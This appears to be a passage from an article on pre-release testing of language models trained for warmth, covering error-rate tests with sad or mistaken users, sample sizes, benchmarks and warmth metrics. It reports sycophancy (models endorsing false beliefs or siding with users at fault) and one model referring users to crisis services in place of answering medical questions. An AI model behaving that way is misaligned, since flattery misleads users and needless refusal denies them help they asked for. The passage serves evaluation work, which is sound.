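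A developer can still use these ratings to measure whether users felt heard, and have separate raters judge whether the advice was good. Those raters could first read the conflict from the other person's side. Cheng and colleagues found that the affirming model was less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective, so a rubric for supportiveness could score both. A developer could also ask users for a second rating a few weeks later, when they know how taking the advice turned out.

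### Tests before release

Given these findings, developers should test the model before and after warmth training on at least four versions of each factual question: plain, with an expression of sadness, with a false belief, and with both. The model should answer in free text. Suppose its error rate rises from 20 to 26 per cent on plain questions and from 30 to 40 per cent when the user states a false belief. Warmth training has then added 6 points of general error, plus 4 points of sycophantic error when the user states a false belief. Some of the stated beliefs should be true, because otherwise a model that has learned to contradict everyone would pass.

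The test needs enough questions to detect a modest loss. Suppose training turns 12 per cent of the answers from right to wrong and 7 per cent from wrong to right, a net loss of 5 percentage points. The developer would need about 600 questions in each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that loss. Disinfo and MASK, with 125 items each, are too small for this.

Where the emotion appears in a message can matter as much as which emotion it is. EMOFACT, a benchmark from the INSAIT team, adds a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after each of 1,664 test items. Untuned Llama 3.1 8B scored 43 per cent on medical reasoning without the added sentence, 42 per cent with it before the question and 17 per cent with it after. The model sometimes referred the user to crisis services instead of answering. This drop occurred without warmth training, which is another reason to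 test the starting model too.

A second comparison model, fine-tuned on the same prompts with neutral answers, would show how much of any loss comes from warmth. If the developer trains with a reward, she can instead train the comparison model with the weight on warmth set to zero. She should also run the tests with the system prompt that users will get, since a prompt alone changed the results for several models.

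Factual questions don't test the model's advice, so the developer also needs test cases about personal conflicts in which independent readers agree that the user was at fault. She can count how often the model takes the user's side and how often it mentions the other person's view. To test candour under pressure, she can ask the model what it believes about a topic, then check whether it contradicts that answer when a user presses for a different one or an instruction calls for one.

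Anyone who trains a model for warmth also has to check that it became warmer, and the choice of measure matters. The INSAIT team compared automatic measures with people's judgements of which of two replies was more empathetic. GPT-4o's choices matched people's 78 per cent of the time. Those of SocioT Warmth, Oxford's measure, matched only 31 per cent of the time, worse than guessing. SocioT Warmth was designed to detect the language of close relationships rather than empathy, and it gave "OK." a higher score than a long sympathetic reply.

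The developer should set a separate limit on extra errors for each condition before seeing the results. In the Oxford experiment, the warmth-trained Llama 8B would have passed on plain questions, where its error rate was a quarter of a percentage point higher than the original model's. It would have failed with sad users who stated a false belief, where its error rate was 15 points higher.
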